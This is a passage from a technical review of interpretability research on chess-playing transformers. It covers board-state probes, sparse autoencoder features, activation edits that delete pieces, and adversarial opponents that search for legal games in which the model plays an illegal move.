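However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If a knight has moved from f3 to e5 but the probe still places it on f3, the probe makes two errors, one on each square. A missed castling move can produce four. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult positions. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes became steadily worse at locating pieces as games went on, but accuracy over all squares stayed high because the probes correctly identified the growing number of empty squares.

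It is possible to do without the assumption. If e is the average number of wrong squares per board, and k is the average number on boards that have any errors, then:

share of perfect boards = 1 − e/k

Since k is at least 1, this gives a lower bound on the share. The table also shows the result for k = 2, which would hold if a typical error put one piece on the wrong square.

| Model | Squares correct | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Two errors per faulty board |
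|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, Lichess games | 99.6% | 74% | 77% | 87% |
| 8 layers, Lichess games | 99.1% | 42% | 56% | 71% |
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.2% | 49% | 60% | 74% |

The estimate from independent errors is close to the minimum, so the real share of perfect boards is probably higher, though it may not be high at every stage of the game. If all of the larger model's errors were spread evenly over half of the positions, about 80% of all boards would be perfect, but only 60% of those in the difficult half.

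Karvonen doesn't report the share of positions that the probe gets entirely right. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of Karvonen's post, which gave the 99.2% figure, pointed out that a probe could score this well and still get only 50% of positions entirely right, and asked whether Karvonen had measured the share. The question has no reply in the thread. The reader's 50% is almost exactly the lowest possible value in the table. Karvonen's post shows one position that the probe reconstructs perfectly, but the share can't be determined from a single example. Measuring it would only require counting the test positions in which all 64 predictions are correct.

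### Human games and random games

Karvonen suspected that the Othello model trained on human games had a poor internal representation of the board because it had seen too few games. The chess result supports this, but Karvonen changed both the game and the amount of data, so the result can't separate their effects.

Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on both kinds of game, using datasets of several sizes. Their models have 12 layers and 86 million parameters and read UCI text. Unlike Karvonen's probes, theirs read the last layer, label pieces as white or black, and use one group for both players' moves. The table gives the results for models trained only to predict the next token. The last column counts squares that have a piece or where the probe predicts one.

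| Training games | Squares correct | Correct on squares with a piece |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 500,000 human (Millionbase) | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 97.0% | 91.8% |

Piece positions were easier to read from models trained on more random games, and with 500,000 games of each kind, they were easier to read from the model trained on human games. Human play doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning the board, so the small dataset is the more likely cause of the poor Othello result. The comparison is somewhat unfair to random games, because they are longer (97 single moves on average, against 75 in Millionbase) and scatter the pieces more, which makes the positions harder to guess.

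Human openings are so regular that a probe could locate many pieces by identifying the opening, even if the activations held no record of individual squares. Random games have no such openings, yet a last-layer probe still gets 95.5% of squares right after training on 10 million of them.

Balogh and Jelasity's description of most of their probes as on par with Karvonen's or better is too favorable for the models in the table. An accuracy of 97.0% on Lichess games means nearly two wrong squares per board, over three times as many as for Karvonen's 8-layer model. Some of the difference may come from probing the last layer, since Karvonen's probes were most accurate at an earlier one, and some may come from the labels. Balogh and Jelasity's higher scores come from models trained together with a probe, so that training directly rewarded making the board readable.

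Their 97.0% is still far above the 86% that Karvonen got with white and black labels. In that model, the absolute colour of many pieces also appears to be linearly readable. A piece's square helps to predict its colour, since a pawn on the second row, for example, is usually white, but the square becomes less useful as the pieces mix.

Balogh and Jelasity also found that their probes were biased towards "empty". When the activations don't clearly indicate what is on a square, a probe minimises its average loss by predicting the most common class. They tried to correct this by giving squares with pieces 2 to 20 times as much weight in training, but this helped only slightly and reduced accuracy somewhat elsewhere. Karvonen's probes have high F1 scores for each type of piece, which suggests that they have much less of this bias.

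### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Working out where the pieces are from a game record requires tracking moves and captures. Finding the knight on c6, for example, requires determining which knight moved there and whether it has been captured since. A linear probe can't do this from the characters in the record, because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A probe on an untrained network also mostly fails for pieces that have moved. The trained network must therefore compute the positions itself, and its activations contain the result.

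Attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, as a linear probe does. Any later layer could therefore pick out the knight on c6 as easily as the probe does, but the probe can't show whether any of them does.

Errors by the probe are just as ambiguous, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a model has lost track of the board. The model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 10 million random games makes legal moves 99.86% of the time in test games, yet the last-layer probe is wrong on about one in eight occupied squares. Many of those pieces may not affect whether the chosen move is legal. The model may also encode their locations in earlier layers, or in a form that the probe can't read.

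Balogh and Jelasity looked for signs that the model uses the information the probe reads by comparing two gradients at the last layer. These gradients give the directions in which a small change to the activations would most affect the probe's loss and the next-token loss. If the two tasks relied on the same information, the directions should be similar. In the Lichess model, the average cosine distance between them was 0.966, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the activations.

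This is evidence that the model doesn't use the board at the last layer, but it is only weak evidence about earlier layers. After the last layer, the model only has to convert its activations into probabilities for the next token. If it uses the board to choose a move, it should have mostly done so by then, and any board information still in the activations could be left over. Testing whether the model uses the board requires intervening in earlier layers, which Karvonen did in a separate experiment. The 2026 preprint on the 12-layer model finds that such edits work best in layers before those where its probes are most accurate, so the layer where the board is easiest to read is not necessarily the best place to test whether the model uses it.

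## Features for legality and the computation of the board

Probes read the board after the network has computed it, so they don't show how the network turns a list of moves into a board. Legality also depends on information that piece positions leave out, such as castling rights, and the network still has to combine the positions to detect a check or a pin.

### From a list of moves to a board

Suppose the Ruy Lopez continues with two captures on c6. In UCI notation, the game is e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6. A reader can work out most squares by looking for the last move that mentions them:

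- b5 last appears as a start square, so it is empty.
- c6 last appears as a target square, so the piece that came from d7 is on it. The knight and bishop that were there earlier need no separate step, because each new arrival replaces the previous piece.
- d7 doesn't appear before that move, so the piece that left it was the original pawn.
- h1 never appears, so it still has its rook.

Castling, en passant and promotion each need an extra rule. Working out a piece's type can also take a long search, since a queen that started on d1 and has moved fifteen times has to be traced back through all fifteen moves. A 12-layer network can't do this at one move per layer, but the shape of a move can shorten the search. For example, a piece that moved in an L must be a knight.

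A piece's type is easy to read from PGN, but it is hard to tell which squares are empty. In "4.Bxc6 dxc6", the B identifies a bishop without giving its starting square, so the reader has to infer that the light-squared bishop made the capture and that it left b5 empty.

This procedure follows from the notation, but a trained network may use a different one. In the 2025 workshop paper *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei describes the mechanism as unknown and proposes an algorithm for a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN.

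Some evidence comes from attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer that each weight the earlier tokens differently. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, examined all 144 heads of Toshniwal and colleagues' UCI model. They averaged each head's attention over the first 20 tokens of 1,000 Lichess games and found four common patterns, which account for 37 heads. Of these heads, 32 are in the first seven layers. The most common pattern, found in 20 heads, is attention to one player's earlier moves. Other heads attend only to start squares or only to target squares. One head in layer 3 attends to the start square of the current move when the model predicts where the piece goes.

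These heads could supply the distinctions the lookup depends on, between start and target squares and between the two players' moves. But averaging hides the most important step, which is finding the last arrival on a square. A head that does this for c6 attends to a different place in each game, so its average over many games would look diffuse. Davis and Sukthankar found three diffuse heads in the last layer and suggest that these depend on the position. They deliberately set board state aside, so they didn't test whether any head helps to compute it.

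They also converted each layer's activations directly into move predictions. By layer 9, these were already close to the final output (median cosine similarity 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), although the top move often changed in the last three layers. The games stopped after ten single moves, and a network can predict many opening moves without tracking the board.

Work on Othello found similar heads. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports heads that follow the player's own moves and others that follow the opponent's, even in a one-layer transformer. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* identifies a circuit that computes whether a square is blank, and tests it on 50 games. The paper conjectures that the network determines whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent by combining many heuristic rules rather than running a short algorithm.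 Blank squares are easier to compute because a filled square in Othello never becomes empty again, whereas in chess a square empties whenever a piece leaves it.

A few errors suggest that chess models also rely on rules for particular kinds of move. The 12-layer model in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* makes legal moves 99.9% of the time, and most of its illegal moves come right after a pawn promotion, which is rare in the training data. *ChessGPT* (Gillin, 2026), a personal project on a UCI model trained on about 40,000 games, gives an example in which a probe still classifies e1 as occupied and f1 as empty after White's king has moved from e1 to f1 without castling. A general rule that clears every start square would have cleared e1, although the error may be in the probe rather than the model.

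The evidence for path independence in the 12-layer model comes from comparing activations for different move sequences that reach the same board. These activations were more alike than those for randomly chosen positions, by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviation in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest. This evidence is weaker than it seems because positions that recur often in human games are mostly early ones, so the sequences probably share many moves, and random pairs also differ in the stage of the game. In the deepest layers, the activations may also be alike because the same position leads to the same predicted move. A stricter test would compare activations for the same board with activations for boards that differ by one piece.

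### Features found without labels

A probe can only find properties that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. It approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Here b is a fixed vector, and each feature has a direction d and a strength f, which is zero or positive. Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. Researchers hope that each feature represents something a person can recognise.

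Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each, on activations from an 8-layer chess model trained on PGN. They took the activations after layer 6, at the full stop before White's move. Many features only detected characters in the text. Others responded to a knight on f3, to an available en passant capture, or to a rook attacking a queen anywhere on the board.

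They measured this with two scores. Both turn a feature into a yes-or-no detector, which is "on" when the feature's strength exceeds a chosen fraction t of its maximum. For a set G of board properties, such as the 768 combinations of a piece and a square, coverage is:

coverage = average over g in G of the highest F1 that any single feature reaches for g

A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has its own perfect feature.

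Board reconstruction combines the predictions of many features. On 1,000 games, the researchers listed the properties that each feature detects with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property holds whenever at least one of its listed features is on, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board. A feature that responds only to a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3 is precise for both pieces, but it misses every board that has just one of them. Such a feature therefore helps reconstruction much more than coverage.

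| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained model's autoencoders recover much of the board despite being trained without labels, though the researchers used labels to interpret the features. The low coverage suggests that the features often represent combinations of pieces rather than single ones. The chess scores in the table are less certain than they appear, because the paper's appendix gives the best autoencoder scores for piece positions as only 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

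The study of the 12-layer UCI model got a much worse result using an autoencoder with 12,288 features on each layer. Linear probes trained on these features at best matched an ordinary linear probe on layer 3, and in most layers they did worse than a probe on the token and position vectors that enter the network. Edits based on the features barely changed which moves the model treated as legal. The study suggests that an autoencoder mixes unrelated pieces whenever this improves its approximation. Ordinary probes read the board well from the same activations, so the failure comes from the autoencoder rather than the model's board representation.

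### Features for check

In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg looked closely at 30 features that, by the scores above, perfectly classified whether the player to move is in check. They did the work in five days and warn that it may contain bugs.

Many of the features were more specific than "check". One responded to checks from a knight, another to a rook or queen attacking from the side, and another to a bishop or queen attacking from the top left. Two responded to nearly the same thing, a rook or queen above the king. Other features had no clear interpretation, and even the clear ones had exceptions. About half the features in the autoencoder were tied to one part of the notation, such as the character after an x. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore believe that many of the 30 have no effect at the full stop, where the model chooses White's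 move.

To test whether the features affect the predicted move, the researchers set all 30 to 0.3 times their maximum strength while the model ran. The score for K, the letter that begins a king move, rose sharply, whether or not the player was in check. Moving the king is a common response to check, so at least some of these features influence the move as expected. The edit also raised the scores of characters that can't come next in a game record. The report doesn't compare these results with the same edit to 30 unrelated features, and a higher score for K doesn't show that the model would move the king to a safe square.

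PGN marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the 30 features almost never activated, even though the king was still in check, and the model's probability of a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%. The features therefore seem to depend mainly on the plus sign, and the network may not need to look for attackers to activate them.

The model can still detect check from the position. When the text stopped just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time, though the report doesn't give the false positive rate. In a correct game record, a missing plus sign means the move did not give check, so deleting one makes the text contradict the position. The 60% may reflect a compromise between the two that involves features other than the 30 studied.

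UCI notation does not mark check, so a model trained on it has to infer check from the moves. This may partly explain the high error rates that Toshniwal and colleagues found for kings in check.

### Probes for legality

A network could represent legality directly, for example with a direction in activation space for "the knight on c6 can't move". Or it could represent only the pieces and work out what is legal as it chooses a move. Karvonen and colleagues made the most relevant measurements, again after layer 6 at the full stop. The table gives F1 scores for some of the properties they tested.

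| Property | Linear probe | Linear probe, untrained network | Autoencoder coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
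| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Probes can recover both castling rights and en passant. The castling score is less impressive than it looks, because a probe on an untrained network reaches 0.89, probably by detecting the stage of the game. The perfect score for check could come from the plus sign that marks check a few characters earlier. The untrained network's score of zero doesn't rule this out, since random attention may not carry the plus sign to the full stop in a usable form.

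The probe for legal squares comes closest to measuring legality. It identifies the squares that some piece can legally reach but not which piece can reach them, so even a perfect score would not give a list of legal moves. It also reads a late layer of a model that nearly always predicts legal moves, where the activations must already reflect a preference for some legal squares. Scoring the probe only on legal moves that people almost never play could separate legality from this preference.

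Another difficulty is that a linear probe may predict most legal squares correctly from piece positions alone. It can't predict all of them, because whether a bishop can reach a6 depends on several squares being empty at once, and a weighted sum of separate facts can't express this for every arrangement. A natural baseline is the same probe trained on the true board instead of the activations. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports this baseline for pins in a network that receives the board as input, but Karvonen and colleagues don't report one for their model trained on move text.

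Pins are hard to read from this 8-layer model, although Karvonen lists pinned pieces among the rules that a larger model, with 50 million parameters, learned. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the 8-layer model doesn't seem to represent pins linearly, and that further experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. The low score also reflects their label, which covers any pin on the board, whereas choosing a move depends on whether a particular piece is pinned. The model could have a separate direction for each of these cases without having one for "there is a pin".

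The score of 0.72 for these ambiguous moves may also be low because the probe reads the activations too early. At the full stop, the model only has to predict the next character, such as N for a knight move. The letter that tells two knights apart comes after the N, so the model may not need that information yet.

Gillin also trained probes for tactical themes, including pins and forks, and found them only slightly better than chance. The labels came from Lichess puzzles, whose themes can describe a tactic several moves ahead, so these probes didn't test whether the model represents pins already on the board. Gillin's probe for the side to move had perfect accuracy at every layer, but in UCI text the side to move depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even.

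These probes don't show whether the model has a separate code for legality or derives it from the pieces. An intervention could provide better evidence. In the Ruy Lopez after 3...d6, one could remove the bishop on b5 from the activations in an early layer and check whether a later layer represents the pinned knight on c6 as free to move. If it does, the network computes the pin from its representation of the pieces.

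## Editing the board held inside a model

Karvonen tested whether the chess models use their internal board by deleting pieces from it while leaving the game text unchanged. A model that chooses its moves from this board should stop moving a deleted piece and treat its square as empty.

### Deleting the piece that is about to move

Suppose the model predicts that White's pawn will move from c2 to c3. Karvonen subtracts the c2 probe's vector for "my pawn" from the residual stream at several layers, and removes the pawn from a copy of the real board. He then gives the edited model the original game text and samples five moves from its output probabilities. The edit succeeds if these moves are legal on the altered board.

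Karvonen tested 5,000 positions, each time deleting a piece that the model was about to move from its internal board. Deleting any other piece would usually be uninformative, since a model about to move a knight can usually do so with or without the pawn on c2. The method follows the Othello edits by Nanda and colleagues. Karvonen also tried adding the vector for an empty square, but subtracting the piece's vector alone worked best.

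| Model | Edit | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

For the larger model, the edit raises the share of moves that are legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves use the piece that is no longer there.

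A successful edit should lower the score on the real board somewhat, so the drop from 99.9% to 85.4% does not by itself show damage. If c2 is empty on the altered board, a white queen on d3 can move there, but the move is illegal on the real board because White's own pawn is still on c2. A model that followed the altered board perfectly would score 100% on that board and less than 100% on the real one.

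This drop also helps to answer an objection to the 92%. The edit might only stop the model from moving the pawn on c2, without changing how it treats the square. Most moves that are legal on the altered board are also legal on the real one, so a model that simply avoided the deleted piece would get a very high score on both. The edited 16-layer model doesn't fit this description. Of its moves, 14.6% were illegal on the real board and 8.0% were illegal on the altered board. Even if all of the 8.0% were illegal on both boards, the share of moves that only the altered board allows would be at least:

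14.6% − 8.0% = 6.6%

The same calculation gives 8.6% for the 8-layer model. Without the edit, the share can't exceed 0.1% or 0.2%. Unless the deleted piece is a king, a move of this kind has to land on the vacated square or pass over it. Suppressing one piece's moves can't produce such a move, so compared with the 92%, the 6.6% is better evidence that the edit changes the board the model works from.

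### Choosing the layers and the strength

These results come from the best settings Karvonen found in a search that was not exhaustive. For the 16-layer model, the edit covers every second layer from 5 to 13. For the 8-layer model, it covers layers 4 to 7. Editing a single layer of the 8-layer model can work almost as well, but only at the right depth. (The paper's text calls its best layer 4 rather than 5, probably because it counts from zero.)

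| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board | Difference from no edit (41.0%), in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing layer 1 alone is much worse than making no edit. A single-layer edit has to be larger, and at layer 1 it seems to disrupt the model's predictions instead of removing the piece.

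An edit at layer 8, the last layer, leaves the score about the same as without an edit. This fits Balogh and Jelasity's finding that the last layer's board information and the model's predictions are largely independent. The edit works best when several layers remain to process the change. The layer 8 result also counts against the idea that the vector for a pawn on c2 directly lowers the probability of moving that pawn, because the edit should then work well just before the output.

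The edit also has side effects. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe no longer detected it there, but the other pawns had become less distinct too. Some interference is hard to avoid because one group of probes has 64 × 13 = 832 vectors, and a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors. Subtracting one vector therefore also changes the outputs for others that partly point the same way.

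A weak push may leave the piece in place, and a strong one may damage the rest of the board. To estimate how much a better choice of strength could help, Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move, and at least one produced legal moves in about 98% of cases. This figure is an upper bound rather than the result of a usable method, because choosing the strength required first checking the moves against the altered board. Trying many strengths also gives the model more chances to produce legal moves by luck.

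Karvonen also tried calculating the strength from the probe. Let A be the activation vector, P the probe's vector for the piece, and V the vector to subtract. The probe's output for the piece is A·P. After subtracting V with strength s, it becomes:

(A − sV)·P = A·P − s(V·P)

Setting this equal to a target value t and solving for s gives:

s = (A·P − t)/(V·P)

For example, if A·P = 4, t = −10 and V·P = 7, then s = (4 + 10)/7 = 2, and the new output is 4 − 2 × 7 = −10, which equals t. If V is P rescaled to length 1, then V·P is the length of P, which is fixed, so the formula subtracts more of V when the probe detects the piece more strongly.

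With a target of −10, this worked well but was consistently 1 to 2% worse than using one fixed strength everywhere. One possible reason is that the formula controls only one output of the probe and ignores the effect on other squares. The target is also far lower than needed to change the probe's answer. If the other outputs for the square stayed the same, a drop from 4 to −10 would divide the odds of "my pawn" against any other class by e^14, or more than a million.

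### Strength and the length of the game

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, studied how the best strength changes during a game. They used a 12-layer model trained on UCI text and this edit:

x′ = x + η × ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ × u/‖u‖

Here x is the activation vector, u is the negative of the probe's vector for the piece, and η is the strength of the edit. The double bars stand for a vector's length, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that a transformer applies to the residual stream before passing it to a layer. In one example, the model gave a probability of 76.4% to moving White's pawn on e4. After an edit with η = 1 deleted that pawn, the model gave 39% to moving the pawn on d2 and 30% to moving the knight on g1.

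They ran such deletions over the first 25 moves of 500 games, with η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They found that the best strength at move x is approximately:

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

From this they conclude that the strength should decay exponentially with the length of the input. But their formula gives 0.56 for move 1, 0.39 for move 2 and 0.33 for move 3, and after that it falls by less than one step of their search, so for most of the game it amounts to a constant strength of about 0.3. With a suitable strength such as this, the edits succeeded 92% of the time on every move but the first. They describe the first move as peculiar, because it needs a stronger edit and tolerates one that is far too strong. The range of strengths that work narrows as the game goes on.

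Davis and Sukthankar conjecture that the best strength falls because each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the tokens before it, and because later activations contain more detailed information, which a strong push can overwrite. Differences in activation length could also explain the fall. LayerNorm brings all vectors to roughly the same length, so a given η produces a push of roughly the same size everywhere. If activations are longer at the start of a game, they need a larger η for the same relative change. Measuring their lengths would be a simple check.

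### A score for the whole prediction

The longer study of this model, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tests nearly 500,000 edits. Instead of sampling moves, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could be part of a legal move. For a board B with a set G(B) of such tokens, the legal-move probability mass is:

LMPM(B) = sum of p(v) over all tokens v in G(B)

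This measure uses the model's whole prediction, including probability on moves that five samples would probably miss, but it covers only one token. A start-square token counts as legal if the piece there has any legal move, even if the model would then choose an illegal end square. Scores on this measure are therefore not directly comparable with Karvonen's.

Without an edit, the model puts 99.7% of its probability on tokens that are legal on the real board and 41.0% on tokens that are legal on the board without the chosen piece. The second figure is almost the same as Karvonen's, and the study attributes it to the model giving its most likely move about 60% of the probability on average. Deleting the piece with a linear probe raises the 41.0% to 88.8%.

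The study also tried two kinds of edit based on sparse autoencoders. In one, a linear probe learns to predict the board from the autoencoder's features, and the decoder converts the probe's weights into a vector in the residual stream. In the other, the vector is the difference between the average features in positions with the piece and in positions without it, converted in the same way. Both the preprint and the March 2026 journal version of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* summarise the results as a success rate of 88% for linear probes and 41% for autoencoders. The model scores 41.0% with no edit, so the autoencoder edits had almost no effect, although with more than 400,000 cases even that small improvement was statistically significant.

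The linear edits scored slightly below the 92% in the earlier work. The longer study used η = 0.5 throughout, although 0.3 had worked best for most moves, and this could explain the difference. The edits stop at the 35th token, or after about 17 single moves, so they mostly test openings, where the positions are most familiar to the model.

As a control, adding random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. The direction of the edit clearly matters, but this is a weak control because a random vector in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model might use. Adding the vector for another pawn would be a stricter control.

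*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows how much the choice of control can matter. In a network that takes a board as input, edits along a direction for pins changed the network's evaluations of positions. Edits of the same strength along a direction for a broader property, a king and a long-range piece standing on one line, changed them even more, although the two directions were nearly perpendicular. The recommended move rarely changed. Edits that delete a piece from a language model's board are less open to this problem because their expected result is more specific than a changed evaluation. But neither Karvonen's paper nor the longer study reports what happens when the edit deletes the wrong piece.

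Deletion worked for most pieces and squares. The main exception was a black queen on White's first row, especially on a1. The study suggests that this is linked to the model's difficulties with pawn promotion. But Black has made only about eight moves by the last test position, and a pawn needs at least five to promote. Many of the queens on a1 may instead have captured the rook there, so promotion may not be the cause.

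### Reading late and editing early

The preprint, unlike the journal version, also compares the layers where probes read the board best with those where edits work best. The probes are most accurate at layers 7 and 8, where they classify 95% of squares correctly. Edits have almost no effect when made to the token vectors that enter the network or after layer 1. They begin to work at layer 3 and become less successful after layer 7.

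At layer 3, deleting a piece already has a substantial effect, even though the probe still gets about six squares per board wrong. The researchers argue that early edits fail because the model has not yet encoded the piece, and late edits fail because it has already used that information. They recommend editing at the layer where the information first appears. In Karvonen's 8-layer model, the effect of edits rises and falls in a similar way, and much of it is lost in the last two layers.

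The researchers' explanation still needs a direct test. Activation size and probe accuracy also differ between layers, and either could affect how well an edit works. One test would be to delete a piece at layer 3 and use a probe to check whether later layers restore it.

### Adding, moving and recolouring pieces

Deleting a piece that is about to move tests only a small part of the board state. These edits never remove one of the opponent's pieces. They also rarely test the rules that Toshniwal and colleagues found hardest for their models. A piece that can move freely is not shielding its king, so deleting it doesn't expose the king to check. A model could pass most of these tests without connecting its internal board to checks or pins.

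The preprint gives one example of a more ambitious edit. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gives a 75.8% probability to the e4 pawn capturing the black pawn on d5. The researchers subtract the vectors for black pawns on d5 and e7 and add those for black pawns on d7 and e5. This turns the position into the one after e2e4 e7e5, where White's e-pawn is blocked and has no legal move. After the edit, the model gives moves by that pawn a negligible probability and moves by the d2 pawn a 76% probability.

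The model's main prediction is legal on the new board, so the edit can do more than suppress a piece. But in human games, the usual move after e2e4 e7e5 is g1f3, so a model that treated the edited position exactly like this opening would probably predict that move. Although this is only one position, it shows that legality is a fairly loose criterion. A stricter test would run the unedited model on e2e4 e7e5 and compare its whole prediction with the edited model's. The same comparison is possible for any edit that produces a position that can also arise in a real game.

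Researchers have tested a wider range of edits in Othello. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect results with probe directions. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed a disc's colour or emptied its square in 1,000 test cases, and also made several such changes at once. The model averaged close to zero errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed.

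Lee and colleagues tried all combinations of ten strengths for each test case, so their result is more comparable to Karvonen's 98% than to the 92% at a fixed strength. They also changed only squares that already had a disc, so they didn't test adding one to an empty square.

Missing moves would be hard to count this way for a chess model trained on human games, because such a model gives almost no probability to legal moves that people avoid. Editing models trained on random games, such as those of Balogh and Jelasity, would avoid this problem.

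Recolouring a chess piece would test whether the model stores its type and colour separately. The preprint's evidence for separate codes is a set of heat maps in which the probe vector for each kind of piece is most similar to the sum of the vectors for its type and its colour, but this pattern could also appear without separate codes. Suppose the model had 12 perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each kind of piece. A probe for "knight" might then learn the sum of the two knight directions, and a probe for "black" the sum of the six black ones. Together, the two probes would include the black knight's direction twice and six others once, so the cosine similarity between their sum and the black knight's direction would be 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. The similarity with any other piece's direction would be at most 0.32. The correct piece would still be the closest match, so only similarities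 well above 0.63 would support separate codes.

An edit could settle more directly whether type and colour are separate. For a black knight on c6, one could subtract the vector for "black" on that square and add the one for "white". If type and colour are separate, Black should stop moving the knight and start trying to capture it, and on White's turn the piece should still move as a knight.

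## Searching for legal games that make a model play illegal moves

The edits that Karvonen made start from ordinary positions, where the unedited models almost never break the rules. The 16-layer model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, its chance of playing 40 moves in a row without one would be:

0.998^40 ≈ 0.92

About one such stretch in thirteen would then contain an illegal move. This average is for positions that come up in ordinary games, so the model could fail much more often in positions that an opponent picks to make it fail.

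Balogh and Jelasity (ICLR 2026) built opponents that search for positions where the model plays an illegal move. These opponents play only legal moves, so each game is legal until the model makes an illegal move.

### What soundness requires

After a legal sequence of moves s, the rules allow a set of next moves W(s). The model answers with one move, m(s), which in the main tests is always built from its most probable tokens. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if:

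m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s after which the game is not over

A single game can prove that a model is unsound, but no number of games without an illegal move can prove that it is sound. The definition covers every legal game, however absurd, but counts only the model's top choice for each move. A model could therefore give 40% of its probability to illegal moves and still be sound, and so could a model that has learned just one legal move for each position.

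A stricter standard would also require completeness, meaning the model can produce every legal continuation. Balogh and Jelasity point out that no method is guaranteed to learn a sound and complete model from examples alone, even for languages much simpler than chess. Soundness without completeness is possible in theory, under reasonable assumptions.

Some mistakes only become visible later in a game. If White's king moves and returns to e1 while the bishop is still on f1, the bishop blocks kingside castling whether or not the model has tracked the king's move. Failing to track that move can lead to illegal castling only after the bishop and knight have left. A test therefore has to continue the game rather than check a single prediction.

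### Twenty-four models and five opponents

The tests cover the 12-layer GPT-2 models from the earlier probe results and others of the same design. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 single moves from their six collections of random, human and Stockfish games. They trained four models on each collection, 24 in total.

One of the four models learned by next-token prediction. Another learned to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every legal end square for the chosen piece. This removes the players' preferences from the training signal, but it needs a program that implements the rules, so the model no longer learns from game records alone. The other two models were trained with the same two methods, alongside a linear board probe.

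The model always plays Black. An opponent takes over White after the first ten moves of a game from the model's training data, and Balogh and Jelasity repeated this with 1,000 different beginnings. They tested five opponents:

- The illegal-move oracle tries every legal move and notes the probability of the model's likeliest illegal reply. It plays the move for which this probability is highest.
- The board-state oracle plays the legal move after which the board probe has the highest loss.
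- Detours, a strategy from earlier work, plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability.
- Random play picks any legal move.
- The last opponent plays the model's own most probable legal move for White.

Suppose the game has reached the Ruy Lopez position after 3...d6, where the knight on c6 is pinned to the black king. The oracle, playing White, could castle or play d2d4. After d2d4, the pin makes it illegal for the knight to capture the pawn with c6d4. If the model gave c6d4 a probability of 0.3% after castling and 2% after d2d4, and no other white move did better, the oracle would play d2d4. It succeeds only when an illegal reply becomes the model's top choice, which may take many such moves.

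### How often the opponents succeed

On test games, the models trained on the three largest collections make legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 models is sound. The table shows the share of games in which each opponent forced an error, for two models with ordinary next-token training. In the last three columns, random legal moves replace the ten familiar opening moves.

| Opponent | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games | Lichess, 20 random moves | Lichess, 40 random moves | Lichess, 60 random moves |
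|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2% | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1% | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
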